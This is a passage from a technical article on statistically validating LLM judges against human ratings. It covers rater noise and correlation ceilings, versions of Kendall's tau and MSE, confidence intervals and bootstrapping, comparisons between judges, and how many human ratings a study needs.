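Both independence assumptions can fail. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, points out that the experts who rated the SummEval summaries could see each other's first-round scores in the second round. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. If raters copy one another's mistakes, the within-item variance falls but the mistakes stay in the mean, and the correction is too small. The judge's errors may also be related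 to the panel's deviations, for example if someone adjusted the judge's prompt to fit the same ratings. The observed MSE is then too low.

### Scoring people against the same target

The average squared difference between two of the three raters is 1.2, twice the within-item variance. Judge C was compared with an average rating, while each rater was compared with another noisy individual, so Judge C's 0.5 does not mean it is more than twice as accurate as a person.

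A fair comparison gives both the same target. We hold out one rater, score that rater and the judge against the mean of the other two, and repeat this for each rater. The noise in a mean of two is 0.6/2 = 0.3, so:

| Scored against the mean of two raters | Own error | Noise in the target | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Held-out rater | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Judge C still does better than a typical rater, but by much less than the unmatched figures suggest.

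*LEXam* (2025) uses this kind of comparison for law exam answers. Three legal experts rated 50 answers from 0 to 10. The researchers held out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or a combination of model judges came closer to the mean of the other two. The judges beat all three experts. The procedure comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They count the items on which the judge is at least as close to the other raters as the held-out rater is, then test whether the judge's lead is statistically significant, with an allowance for the higher cost of human ratings. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. None of their six models passed on SummEval without rated examples in the prompt. With four examples, two models passed on average in tests with 100 items.

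A judge can have a lower MSE than a human rater without rating as a person does. Judge C scores better than a rater whenever its own error is below 0.6, the error of one rater, and a judge that always gave the long-run mean would score 0.3, compared with the rater's 0.9. Calderon and colleagues also prove that a judge that gives the mean of the collected ratings is at least as close to the remaining raters as any held-out rater, on every item. Suppose half of all people would give an answer a 2 and the other half a 4. A judge that gives 3 has an expected squared error of 1 against a random person, while two random people have an expected squared difference of 2. The judge has the lower error even though nobody would give a 3, and its rating doesn't show that opinion is split.

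In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of smoothing is common. They replaced one of three human ratings per item with a model's and tested whether agreement within the panel fell by more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 49 of those the model raised agreement. Higher agreement is welcome if the aim is one good rating per item, but not if a study needs to preserve differences of opinion. For such studies, they offer a version of the test that also fails judges for raising agreement too much. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that rated at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

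### The correlation ceiling

Rater noise also limits correlations. The reliability of a panel is the share of the variance in its mean ratings that comes from real differences between items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows that even a perfect judge, one that always gives the long-run mean, can reach a Pearson correlation of only the square root of this reliability.

The proof is short. The panel's mean is the long-run mean plus noise that is unrelated to it, so the covariance of the two means is just the variance of the long-run mean. Dividing by both standard deviations leaves

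ceiling = √(variance of the long-run means / variance of the panel means)

The variance of the ten panel means is 0.84 with n − 1 as the divisor, which Cumlin uses here. Subtracting the noise of 0.2 leaves 0.64, so the reliability is 0.76 and the ceiling is 0.87. Judge C's correlation of 0.62 is about 71% of the ceiling. These figures are only an illustration, since Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

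The squared ceiling should predict how well two similar panels agree. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of existing datasets into halves and making the prediction from one half. For a set of 4,974 speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. The prediction was less accurate for another speech dataset, where the predicted correlation was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

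The ceiling helps to find the cause of a low correlation. A model that predicts speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings over a whole dataset, where the ceiling was 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Noisier ratings explain some of the drop, but the model was also much further below the ceiling on those clips.

With few raters, the highest correlation a model can reach can be very low. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in images. A single rating per image would have limited any model to a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.78 for ten ratings per image and 0.87 for twenty.

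The same square root works approximately for quadratic weighted kappa if the judge's mean and spread match the reference. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that the kappa between two human raters, which researchers often use as the upper limit instead, is too low. In one simulation with scores from 0 to 10 and fairly noisy raters, two raters had a kappa of 0.68. A scorer as noisy as one rater could expect a kappa of about 0.75 against the two raters' rounded mean score, and a perfect scorer reached 0.89. A judge with a kappa of 0.75 would therefore look better than a human by the usual standard, although it would only be as accurate as one rater.

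### Why tau needs a different estimate

The square-root formula doesn't apply to Kendall's tau, because tau is calculated from the order of pairs, not from variances. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) shows that the chance of noise reversing a pair depends on the distance between the two true values, so the expected tau depends on how the true values are distributed.

For example, suppose two large sets of items have panel means with a reliability of 0.8, which limits Pearson's correlation to 0.89 in both. In the first set, true quality follows a normal distribution, and a perfect judge's tau-b against the noisy panel means would be about 0.70. In the second, nine items in ten are equally good and the rest are equally bad, and a perfect judge's tau-b would be only about 0.42. The judge correctly ties most of the pairs, but noise in the panel means orders those items arbitrarily, and tau-b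 penalizes the judge for the ties.

One way to estimate the highest tau a judge can reach is to simulate the ratings. We assume a distribution of true quality, add noise with the measured within-item variance, round to the rubric's levels if necessary, and calculate the tau of a perfect judge. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the assumed distribution matches the real one.

Holding out raters avoids that assumption. For the ten items, tau-b against the mean of the other two raters is:

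| Held-out rater | Rater's tau-b | Judge C's tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Rater 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Rater 3 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Judge C's original 0.56 looked mediocre, but human raters don't reproduce one another's order very well either. Judge C's average is higher only because of the comparison with Rater 3, and it does worse than the other two raters. The separate results are worth publishing when there are only a few raters.

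The held-out result shows what a typical person achieves, and a judge can exceed it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked survey questions by how much answers differed with ideology. The ranking from half of the respondents had a correlation of 0.47 with a model's predictions, but only 0.35 with the ranking from the other half. Each half's ranking contains sampling noise, while the model's predictions add none of their own.

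### Agreement on clear and contested items

A single coefficient for a whole dataset mixes items that everyone rates alike with items that divide people. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend grouping items by how much the human raters agree. These are their results for Mistral Large's ratings of the relevance of SummEval summaries:

| Summaries | Alpha between experts | Alpha, judge and median expert | Tau, judge and median expert | Tau, judge and one expert |
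|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| All three experts agree (14%) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All three experts differ (19%) | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Across all the summaries, the judge appears to agree with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. On the summaries where the experts were unanimous, its agreement with them is far lower than their agreement with each other, and on the most contested ones it seems to be much higher. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human ratings can create the illusion that a judge matches people. In a simulation, even a judge that chose ratings at random produced this illusion. This can happen because when two people disagree about an item, a random third rating can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

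But grouping the items by how much the experts agreed distorts the comparison. The experts' alpha on unanimous items had to be 1.00, because the researchers selected those items for their agreement. A fourth expert would probably not have matched them perfectly either. The comparison also uses different baselines, since it measures the judge against the median expert but the experts against each other.

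He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for both problems. They reanalysed three datasets on software, using held-out raters as the human baseline. One contains 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. Half of the messages were contested, meaning that the ratings spanned at least two levels, and on those GPT-4 seemed to have a clear lead:

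| Contested commit messages | Alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 against the median of six people | 0.63 |
| People against each other | 0.40 |
| Held-out person against the median of the other five | 0.57 |

Matching the target reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, and the lead was no longer statistically significant. When three raters decided which messages were contested and the other three provided the ratings, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with one rater at a time.

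Matching was not enough for the second dataset, which contains summaries of computer code. On contested ratings of whether a summary covered the code adequately, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out baseline by 0.43. He and colleagues then used one human rater as the judge and let the other two determine which summaries were contested. The human judge also appeared to lead, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

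People can't on average be better than other people, so this lead must come from how the items were selected. Some items count as contested only because one of the raters happened to give an odd rating. Selecting those items lowers the measured agreement between these raters, but it doesn't affect a judge whose ratings weren't used in the selection.

Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline in all nine comparisons, although one gap was small and another was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall than these older judges. The results cover only software tasks, but the two distortions can arise with any ratings. When items are grouped by agreement, one set of raters should form the groups and another should provide the reference. In He and colleagues' design, this takes at least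 six raters per item.

### Reliable panels that disagree

More raters reduce noise, but they can't show whether the panel was the right one to ask. SummEval has a second set of ratings by five crowdworkers for the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan compared one judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, with both panels:

| | Mean of three experts | Mean of five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
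| One panel member's correlation with the rest of the panel | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Correlation ceiling | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.91 |

The ranges cover coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well, so careless answers don't explain the gap. The judge's weakness doesn't explain it either, because the experts' mean rating correlated just as poorly with the crowdworkers' ratings (0.01 to 0.07). Increasing the size of the model 64-fold raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its average correlation with the crowdworkers near zero.

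The experts and crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the 16 summarisation programs accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article was summarised, so they would be a poor reference for comparing summarisation programs, even though they were reliable.

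A correction for noise can't reveal this problem. Dividing a correlation of 0.04 by a ceiling of 0.91 still gives 0.04, which looks like a failure of the judge. Narayanan doesn't establish why the panels differ or which one is right, though the experts' second round may have contributed to the difference. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little without a description of who those humans were and how they worked.

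### Items with several defensible ratings

Even a single rater may think that an answer could reasonably get a 3 or a 4, but the form accepts only one number. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that such forced choices can make the wrong judge look best. If people and a judge both accept 3 and 4, but people tend to write down 4 and the judge 3, they appear to disagree.

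They propose instead asking for every rating that could reasonably apply. For each level, they calculate the share of raters who accept it and the share of the judge's runs that accept it, square the difference, and add up the squares across levels. Suppose 60% of raters accept 3 and 90% accept 4, while the judge accepts 3 in 80% of its runs and 4 in 70%. The result is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The ordinary squared error would be 1 if the human reference were 4 and the judge answered 3.

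Averaged over items, this is also a mean squared error, but it compares shares of raters rather than positions on the scale. It therefore doesn't assume equal steps between levels. However, it ignores the distance between them, so wrongly accepting a 1 adds no more to the error than wrongly accepting a 3.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. In a task on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for several acceptable ratings, Mistral Small was the best at deciding which comments to filter out, and Claude's decisions matched the human ones 30% less well. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to model which other ratings people would have accepted, and the size of the effect depends on the assumptions they made.

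The simplest remedy is to tell raters and judges what to do when several levels fit, for example to give the lower one. For ratings that already exist, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to rate a small subset again in both formats. In their simulations, re-rating 100 items was enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

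## Grouping the items and deciding how many are needed

The ten items in the example are unrelated. In many studies, though, several AI systems respond to the same prompts, and a researcher has to decide which responses to compare before calculating tau. In the example below, tau is 0, 0.67 or 1 depending only on this decision. Each result also depends on which prompts and systems were sampled, so it needs an interval to show how precise it is.

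### Four ways to calculate tau

Suppose four systems, W to Z, each respond to two prompts, and people and a judge rate all eight responses:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, judge | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt 2, human | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 2, judge | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Average, human | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Average, judge | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

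Prompt 1 is hard and every response to it is poor, while prompt 2 is easy. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch and colleagues describe four ways to calculate a correlation from ratings like these:

| Calculation | tau-b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over all items at once (pooled) | 0.67 | Does the judge put any two responses in the human order, whatever the prompt? |
| Within each prompt, then averaged | 0 | Can the judge tell which response to a prompt is better? |
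| Within each system, then averaged | 1.00 | Can the judge tell which prompts a system handles badly? |
| On the system averages | 1.00 | Can the judge rank the systems? |

The pooled calculation uses 28 pairs. In 16 of them the two responses belong to different prompts, and the judge gets all 16 right because it rates every response to prompt 2, the better set, above every response to prompt 1. Of the 12 pairs within a prompt, two are concordant, two are discordant, and the judge or the humans tied the other eight. Pooled tau-b is therefore (18 − 2) / 24. Using this judge to pick the best response to each prompt would be no better than picking at random. Yet the judge ranks the systems perfectly, because it overrates X on one prompt and underrates it on the other, and does the reverse with Y.

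With more prompts, the pooled result depends even less on comparisons within a prompt. If N systems respond to M prompts, the share of pairs that compare responses to the same prompt is (N − 1) / (MN − 1). This share is 43% in the example, but 0.015% for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts.

Landesberg used GPT-5 as the judge on data of that size. Pearson's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 when pooled across prompts but 0.27 within prompts, where tau-b averaged 0.26. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. When the judge chose the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice.

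Grouping by prompt doesn't remove every such distortion. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and the improvement to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the similar responses apart. The responses in a validation set should therefore be about as similar as the ones the judge will choose between.

### Grouping and MSE

MSE is the same under the first three calculations. In the example, it is 0.5 over all eight responses and 0.5 for each prompt, and the four systems' values of 0, 1, 1 and 0 also average 0.5. A response's squared error doesn't depend on the other responses in its group, but tau is calculated from pairs, and grouping changes which pairs count.

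This holds only if the groups are the same size. Otherwise, averaging the groups' MSEs gives a response in a small group more weight than one in a large group. Averaging the ratings before computing the squared errors can also change the result. The MSE of the system averages is 0 because the judge's errors cancel when the ratings are averaged.

The constant baseline does depend on grouping. The variance of all eight human ratings is 2.5, five times the judge's MSE of 0.5, but the variance within each prompt is only 0.25. A judge that gave every response the human mean for its prompt would therefore have half this judge's MSE. When a judge has to choose between responses to the same prompt, the within-prompt variance is the more informative baseline.

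### How little a small group can show

Four responses make six pairs. If neither the judge nor the humans give any ties, tau can take only seven values: −1, −0.67, −0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. There are 24 possible orders, and a judge that picked one at random would get 0.67 or higher one time in six, so a good tau on a single prompt is very weak evidence that the judge agrees with the humans.

An average over many prompts is much more informative than tau on a single prompt. The random judge's tau has a standard deviation of 0.49 on one prompt, so its average over 100 prompts would usually fall within 0.1 of zero. But on a five-level scale, many small groups have identical model ratings or identical human ratings for every item. Tau-b is undefined for these groups, so an average leaves them out. Adding up the pair counts from all the prompts and calculating a single tau-b includes them. It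 also gives less weight than averaging does to a prompt with only one untied pair.

### An interval for tau

The usual formula for an interval around tau comes from Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*. It uses the Fisher transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale from −1 to 1 so that the sampling error is closer to a normal distribution:

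1. Calculate z = ½ ln((1 + tau) / (1 − tau)).
2. Calculate the standard error of z, which is √(0.437 / (n − 4)) for n items.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval.
4. Turn each limit back into a tau with (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1).

For a tau of 0.40 from 50 items, z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.097. The limits are 0.233 and 0.615, which correspond to taus of 0.23 and 0.55.

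| Items | 95% interval for a tau of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 to 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.32 to 0.47 |

The first row applies to Judge C, whose tau-a is 0.40. With ten items, that result is compatible with anything from no agreement to very strong agreement on how the items are ordered.

The formula also works in reverse, to find how many items an interval of a given width needs. These figures are from Bonett and Wright's own table:

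| Expected tau | Items for an interval 0.3 wide | Items for an interval 0.2 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 77 | 168 |
| 0.30 | 65 | 143 |
| 0.40 | 57 | 122 |
| 0.50 | 46 | 99 |
| 0.60 | 35 | 73 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many items. At an expected tau of 0.40, the formula gives about 478 items for a width of 0.1.

The formula is for tau-a, and it assumes that the items are independent and that tau is between −0.8 and 0.8. It also assumes that both sets of ratings come from a bivariate normal distribution, possibly after an order-preserving transformation. Such data have no ties, so ratings from 1 to 5 break this assumption. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) point out in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* that a 2002 study found approximations of this kind to be inaccurate.

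They derive variances for tau-a, tau-b and gamma that allow for ties. The formula is simplest when the two sets of ratings are unrelated. For tau-b, the variance is then 4/9 divided by n, multiplied by a factor for each side:

(1 − chance that three random items all tie) / (1 − chance that two random items tie)

If a rater uses five levels equally, these chances are 0.04 and 0.20, so the factor is 1.2. With two such raters, the variance is 0.64 / n, compared with roughly 0.437 / n in the older formula. When tau-b is near zero, the interval should therefore be about 21% wider, and keeping the same width would take nearly 50% more items. If both raters use the levels as unevenly as people do in the ten-item example, the interval should be about 31% wider. Ties hardly change the variance of tau-a in the five-level case, so the error comes mainly from applying a formula for tau-a to tau-b, the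 version most software reports.

These corrections are exact only for large samples in which the judge's ratings are unrelated to the human ratings. If the judge does agree with people, the variance has to be estimated from the data, which an R package from Pohle and colleagues can do. R's standard `cor.test` function gives a confidence interval for Pearson's correlation but not for tau.

### Resampling items, prompts or systems

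The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula for the variance and works for any version of tau:

1. Draw n items at random from the n in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate tau for the drawn items.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

An item drawn twice forms a pair with itself that is tied in both the model and human ratings. Tau-b excludes these pairs, but they lower tau-a by about 1/n of its value, or 10% for ten items and 1% for a hundred. They raise pairwise accuracy because they count as correct.

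The bootstrap doesn't make up for a small sample. *Copula Modeling for Data with Ties* (2016) tested a version designed to preserve ties. In most conditions the intervals contained the true tau about as often as they should, but with 50 items and a tau of 0.25 they did so only about 90% of the time. The ties in that test were fairly mild because they came from rounding one of the two variables to one decimal place. More items could well be needed when both the model and the humans rate from 1 to 5.

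If a study has several responses per prompt, it should draw whole prompts, each with all its responses. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar errors, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that ignoring such correlations makes intervals too narrow. For example, if the squared errors of responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 400 responses, four for each of 100 prompts, carry only as much information as 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160 independent ones.

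Landesberg resampled prompts and got an interval of 0.24 to 0.28 for the average within-prompt tau-b. The interval is narrow only because there were 5,000 prompts. With 100 prompts and the same variation between them, it would run from about 0.12 to 0.40.

For a ranking of systems, the systems are a sample too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared three kinds of bootstrap on three sets of rated summaries. They split the summarisation systems and the documents into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table gives the range of results for one metric, QAEval, over the three datasets:

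| What they resampled | Correlation of system averages | Average correlation within documents |
|---|---|---|
| Systems only | 76–81% | 72–73% |
| Documents only | 58–70% | 62–73% |
| Both | 82–98% | 88–93% |
| Nothing (Fisher formula) | 72–87% | 100% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both, because the results are closest to 95%. But that target is too high, since the correlation in the other half also contains sampling error. A correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both usually gives intervals that are somewhat too wide, and resampling only the systems is about right for system averages. Resampling only the documents gives intervals that are too narrow in every case, so the main warning still holds. These intervals describe how the judge would rank these particular systems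 on new documents, and give little information about new systems.

With few systems, the confidence interval can be very wide. SummEval has 16 systems, and the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might order anywhere from fewer than a tenth to more than half of the pairs of systems wrongly. On a dataset with 58 systems, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

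Rating more responses with the judge helps only a little, because it makes each system's average more precise but doesn't add systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calculated each system's average metric score from all the test documents instead of only those with human ratings. This narrowed the confidence intervals on two datasets by 14% and 12% when both systems and documents were resampled, and by 1% and 6% when only systems were resampled.

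### An interval for MSE

MSE is an average of squared errors, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by √n. Five of Judge C's squared errors are 1 and five are 0. Their standard deviation is 0.53, the standard error is 0.17, and a rough 95% interval around the MSE of 0.5 runs from 0.17 to 0.83. With 100 items and the same mix of errors, the interval would run from 0.40 to 0.60.

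A few large misses can greatly increase the MSE and its standard error. Suppose the model gives one of the 100 items a 1 where people gave a 5, instead of matching their rating exactly. That item's squared error of 16 raises the MSE from 0.50 to 0.66 and its standard error from 0.05 to 0.16. The same change can move tau-a by at most 0.04, because each item is in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs.

The opposite problem is harder to notice. If a judge makes such a miss on 1% of all items, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 contains none. The MSE then comes out about 0.16 too low, and its standard error is also too small. Bootstrapping can't correct this because it only redraws items already in the sample.

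This may partly explain the simulation results in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). With fewer than 100 items, most kinds of bootstrap interval for an average were too narrow on almost every type of data, including scores from 1 to 5. The simulations covered averages of scores, not of squared errors. But squared errors on a 1 to 5 scale are mostly 0 and 1, with an occasional 9 or 16, so there is little reason to expect the bootstrap to do better on them. Reporting the number of misses of two or more levels next to the MSE lets readers see how much the MSE depends on those misses.

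*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge's scores on a five-level scale with human scores on 135 examples. The judge matched the human score on 90 examples, was one level off on 43, and was further off on two. The MSE was 0.38 if those two scores were each off by two levels, and 0.56 if they were each off by four.

### Comparing two judges on the same items

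To find out which of two judges has the lower MSE, it is better to calculate one interval for the difference than to check whether two separate intervals overlap. Both judges rate the same items, and the interval is calculated from the difference between their squared errors on each item. For Judges B and C, the differences on the ten items are 3, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.3, the difference between the two MSEs (0.8 − 0.5). The standard error is 0.37, so the interval runs from −0.42 to 1.02. Because the interval includes zero, ten items are too few to tell which judge is better, even though Judge B gives every item a 4.

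If the two judges had rated separate sets of items, the standard error would have been 0.42. The paired one is smaller because both judges tend to do badly on the same items, such as item 1, and this shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. If x and y are the two judges' ratings and h is the human reference, then

(x − h)² − (y − h)² = (x − y)(x + y − 2h)

so an item on which the judges agree contributes nothing, however wrong they both are. The noise floor from disagreement between human raters also cancels on average, because it adds the same amount to both MSEs.

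The gain is larger when the judges' squared errors are more strongly correlated. Suppose two judges have MSEs of 0.50 and 0.38 on the same 200 items, and each judge's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. Their separate intervals, 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.28 to 0.48, overlap. But if their squared errors have a correlation of 0.7, the interval for the difference in MSE is 0.04 to 0.20, which excludes zero. Overlapping intervals are therefore poor evidence that two judges are equally good.

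One can't subtract the judges' taus item by item, because tau has no value for a single item. One can instead bootstrap the difference by repeatedly drawing a set of items with replacement, calculating both judges' taus on that set, and recording the gap. Alternatively, a permutation test swaps the two judges' ratings on randomly chosen items many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. If the judges differ in severity or spread, one should first put their ratings on a common scale, because otherwise the swapping itself will change the order of the items. For MSE, the ratings should stay as they are, because severity and spread are part of what it measures.

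Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared the two approaches by deliberately weakening ROUGE-1. They calculated it on a random part of each summary's words and checked how often each test found the full version better. The permutation test detected the difference most often. For system averages, the paired bootstrap and Williams' test almost never detected it. Williams' test is common in machine translation and assumes normally distributed scores.

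The same standard deviation of the differences can be used to plan a larger study. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in MSE at the usual 5% level,

items needed = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (difference to detect)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For Judges B and C, the standard deviation is 1.16 and the difference is 0.3, so the study needs 118 items. With separate items for each judge, it would need 156 per judge, or 312 human ratings in all. For tau, one can take the standard error of the gap from a bootstrapped pilot study, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If it is 0.10 with 50 items, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 50 × 2.8² = 392.

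Comparing many judges takes even more items, because the top scorer is often just lucky. In Arawjo's example of eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets, the prompt with the highest accuracy on 20 tickets wasn't the best one 43% of the time. A researcher who tries eight judge prompts on a small validation set has the same problem, and should check the winner on new items.

### How many human ratings to collect

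Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that studies seldom justify the size of their validation samples. Many recent samples are modest. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) validated its judge on 90 responses, each labelled by two people. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used 152 items, of which 30 had a second human label to measure agreement between people. Both studies used categories and reported kappa, but Bonett and Wright's formula can show roughly how precise tau would be with samples of these sizes. A tau of 0.40 would have an interval of about 0.28 to 0.51 with 90 items, and 0.17 to 0.59 with 30. The claim that a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other is usually based on the smaller set of items with a second human label, so it is often the least certain claim in a paper.

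The choice of items matters as well as their number. *Beyond Social Pressure* sampled items to include enough cases of each outcome, which is sensible for finding errors, but a deliberately varied sample can also raise a correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth found that correlations were generally higher, and their confidence intervals narrower, on a dataset of summaries chosen to cover a range of metric scores than on one of summaries chosen at random. A random sample is therefore a safer basis for claims about how well the judge will perform in use.

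Kim and Arawjo both ask a different question, which is how many human ratings a study needs if its aim is to estimate the average human rating. The judge rates all N items, people rate a random n of them, and the researcher uses those n to correct the judge's average. Kim and Arawjo give formulas that turn out to be the same:

effective number of human ratings = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ratings. In Kim's example, r² is 0.70 and the judge rates 2,000 items. People need to rate only 65 of them to get the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. More judge ratings would help little, because even with an unlimited number, people would still need to rate 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 items. Judge C's r² is 0.39, so with that judge the minimum would be about 122.

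Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system or condition and an r² of at least 0.4. At an r² of 0.4, using the judge is roughly equivalent to having 1.5 times as many human ratings. Below 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using. Arawjo's software applies the correction with as few as 15 human ratings, but even 30 are far too few to measure tau precisely. The r² in the formula is an estimate, usually from a small pilot, so it is safer to try a lower value too.

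The correction is necessary even with an excellent judge. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges, significance tests on uncorrected scores from 1 to 5 gave the most false positives when quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because such a judge's scores contain little noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks like a real difference.

Kim also considers allocating more of the human ratings to the kinds of item where the judge is less reliable. In the cases Kim tried, this saved at most about 13%, and barely 2% when the judge's reliability varied moderately. A simple random sample therefore loses little for this purpose and is easier to analyse.

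## When the two measures disagree

In the ten-item example, Judge A has a perfect tau-b and the worst MSE. Real judges can also order items well but have a high MSE, and changing a judge can improve one measure while making the other worse. This often happens because of an offset in the judge's ratings or a change in their spread. A simple correction can remove an offset, but it can't improve a poor ordering.

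### A fine-tuned judge with mixed results

Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model to rate text on eight tasks: the complexity and engagement of short stories, the quality of student essays, the consistency and fluency of news summaries, the quality of Chinese-to-English translations, and the correctness and helpfulness of chatbot responses. The essays and chatbot responses came with a single agreed human score. For the rest, the researchers dropped contested items and used the median human rating as the reference. This removed about 12% of the summary data but 65% of the translations.

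Human ratings rarely come with reasons, so the researchers used a larger model to supply them:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, rated each item 16 times using the human raters' instructions.
2. The researchers kept the first piece of reasoning that ended in the human rating.
3. They trained a model with eight billion parameters, based on Qwen3, to write this reasoning and then the rating.
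4. They kept the version of the model with the highest tau on validation data and scored it on separate test items.

On average, tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281 and MSE fell from 2.193 to 1.752. Tau improved by a statistically significant amount on five of the eight tasks, MSE did on five, and both did on four. But on two tasks, one measure improved while the other worsened. For the consistency of summaries, tau improved from 0.141 to 0.276 while MSE worsened from 2.904 to 3.476. For the engagement of stories, tau worsened from 0.275 to 0.048 while MSE improved from 1.939 to 1.364.

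Neither of those two improvements was significant. Zhang and colleagues used a paired t-test for MSE and a one-sided bootstrap test for tau. They marked only significant improvements, so the published results don't show whether the two deteriorations were significant.

The paper also reports the same tasks with reasoning from other models, with training on ratings alone, and with a different base model:

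| Model and training | Consistency: tau | Consistency: MSE | Engagement: tau | Engagement: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training | 0.141 | 2.904 | 0.275 | 1.939 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 0.276 | 3.476 | 0.048 | 1.364 |
| Qwen3, gpt-oss-120b reasoning | 0.243 | 2.970 | 0.179 | 1.831 |
| Qwen3, GPT-4o reasoning | 0.191 | 2.388 | 0.118 | 1.910 |
| Qwen3, ratings only | 0.193 | 2.666 | 0.166 | 3.101 |
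| Llama, before training | 0.059 | 1.782 | 0.305 | 1.199 |
| Llama, DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 0.128 | 4.018 | 0.292 | 1.108 |

Training on DeepSeek's reasoning made the MSE for consistency much worse in both base models, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain it. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning improved both measures for consistency. For engagement, tau fell in every trained version, though only very slightly for Llama.

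### What the published figures imply

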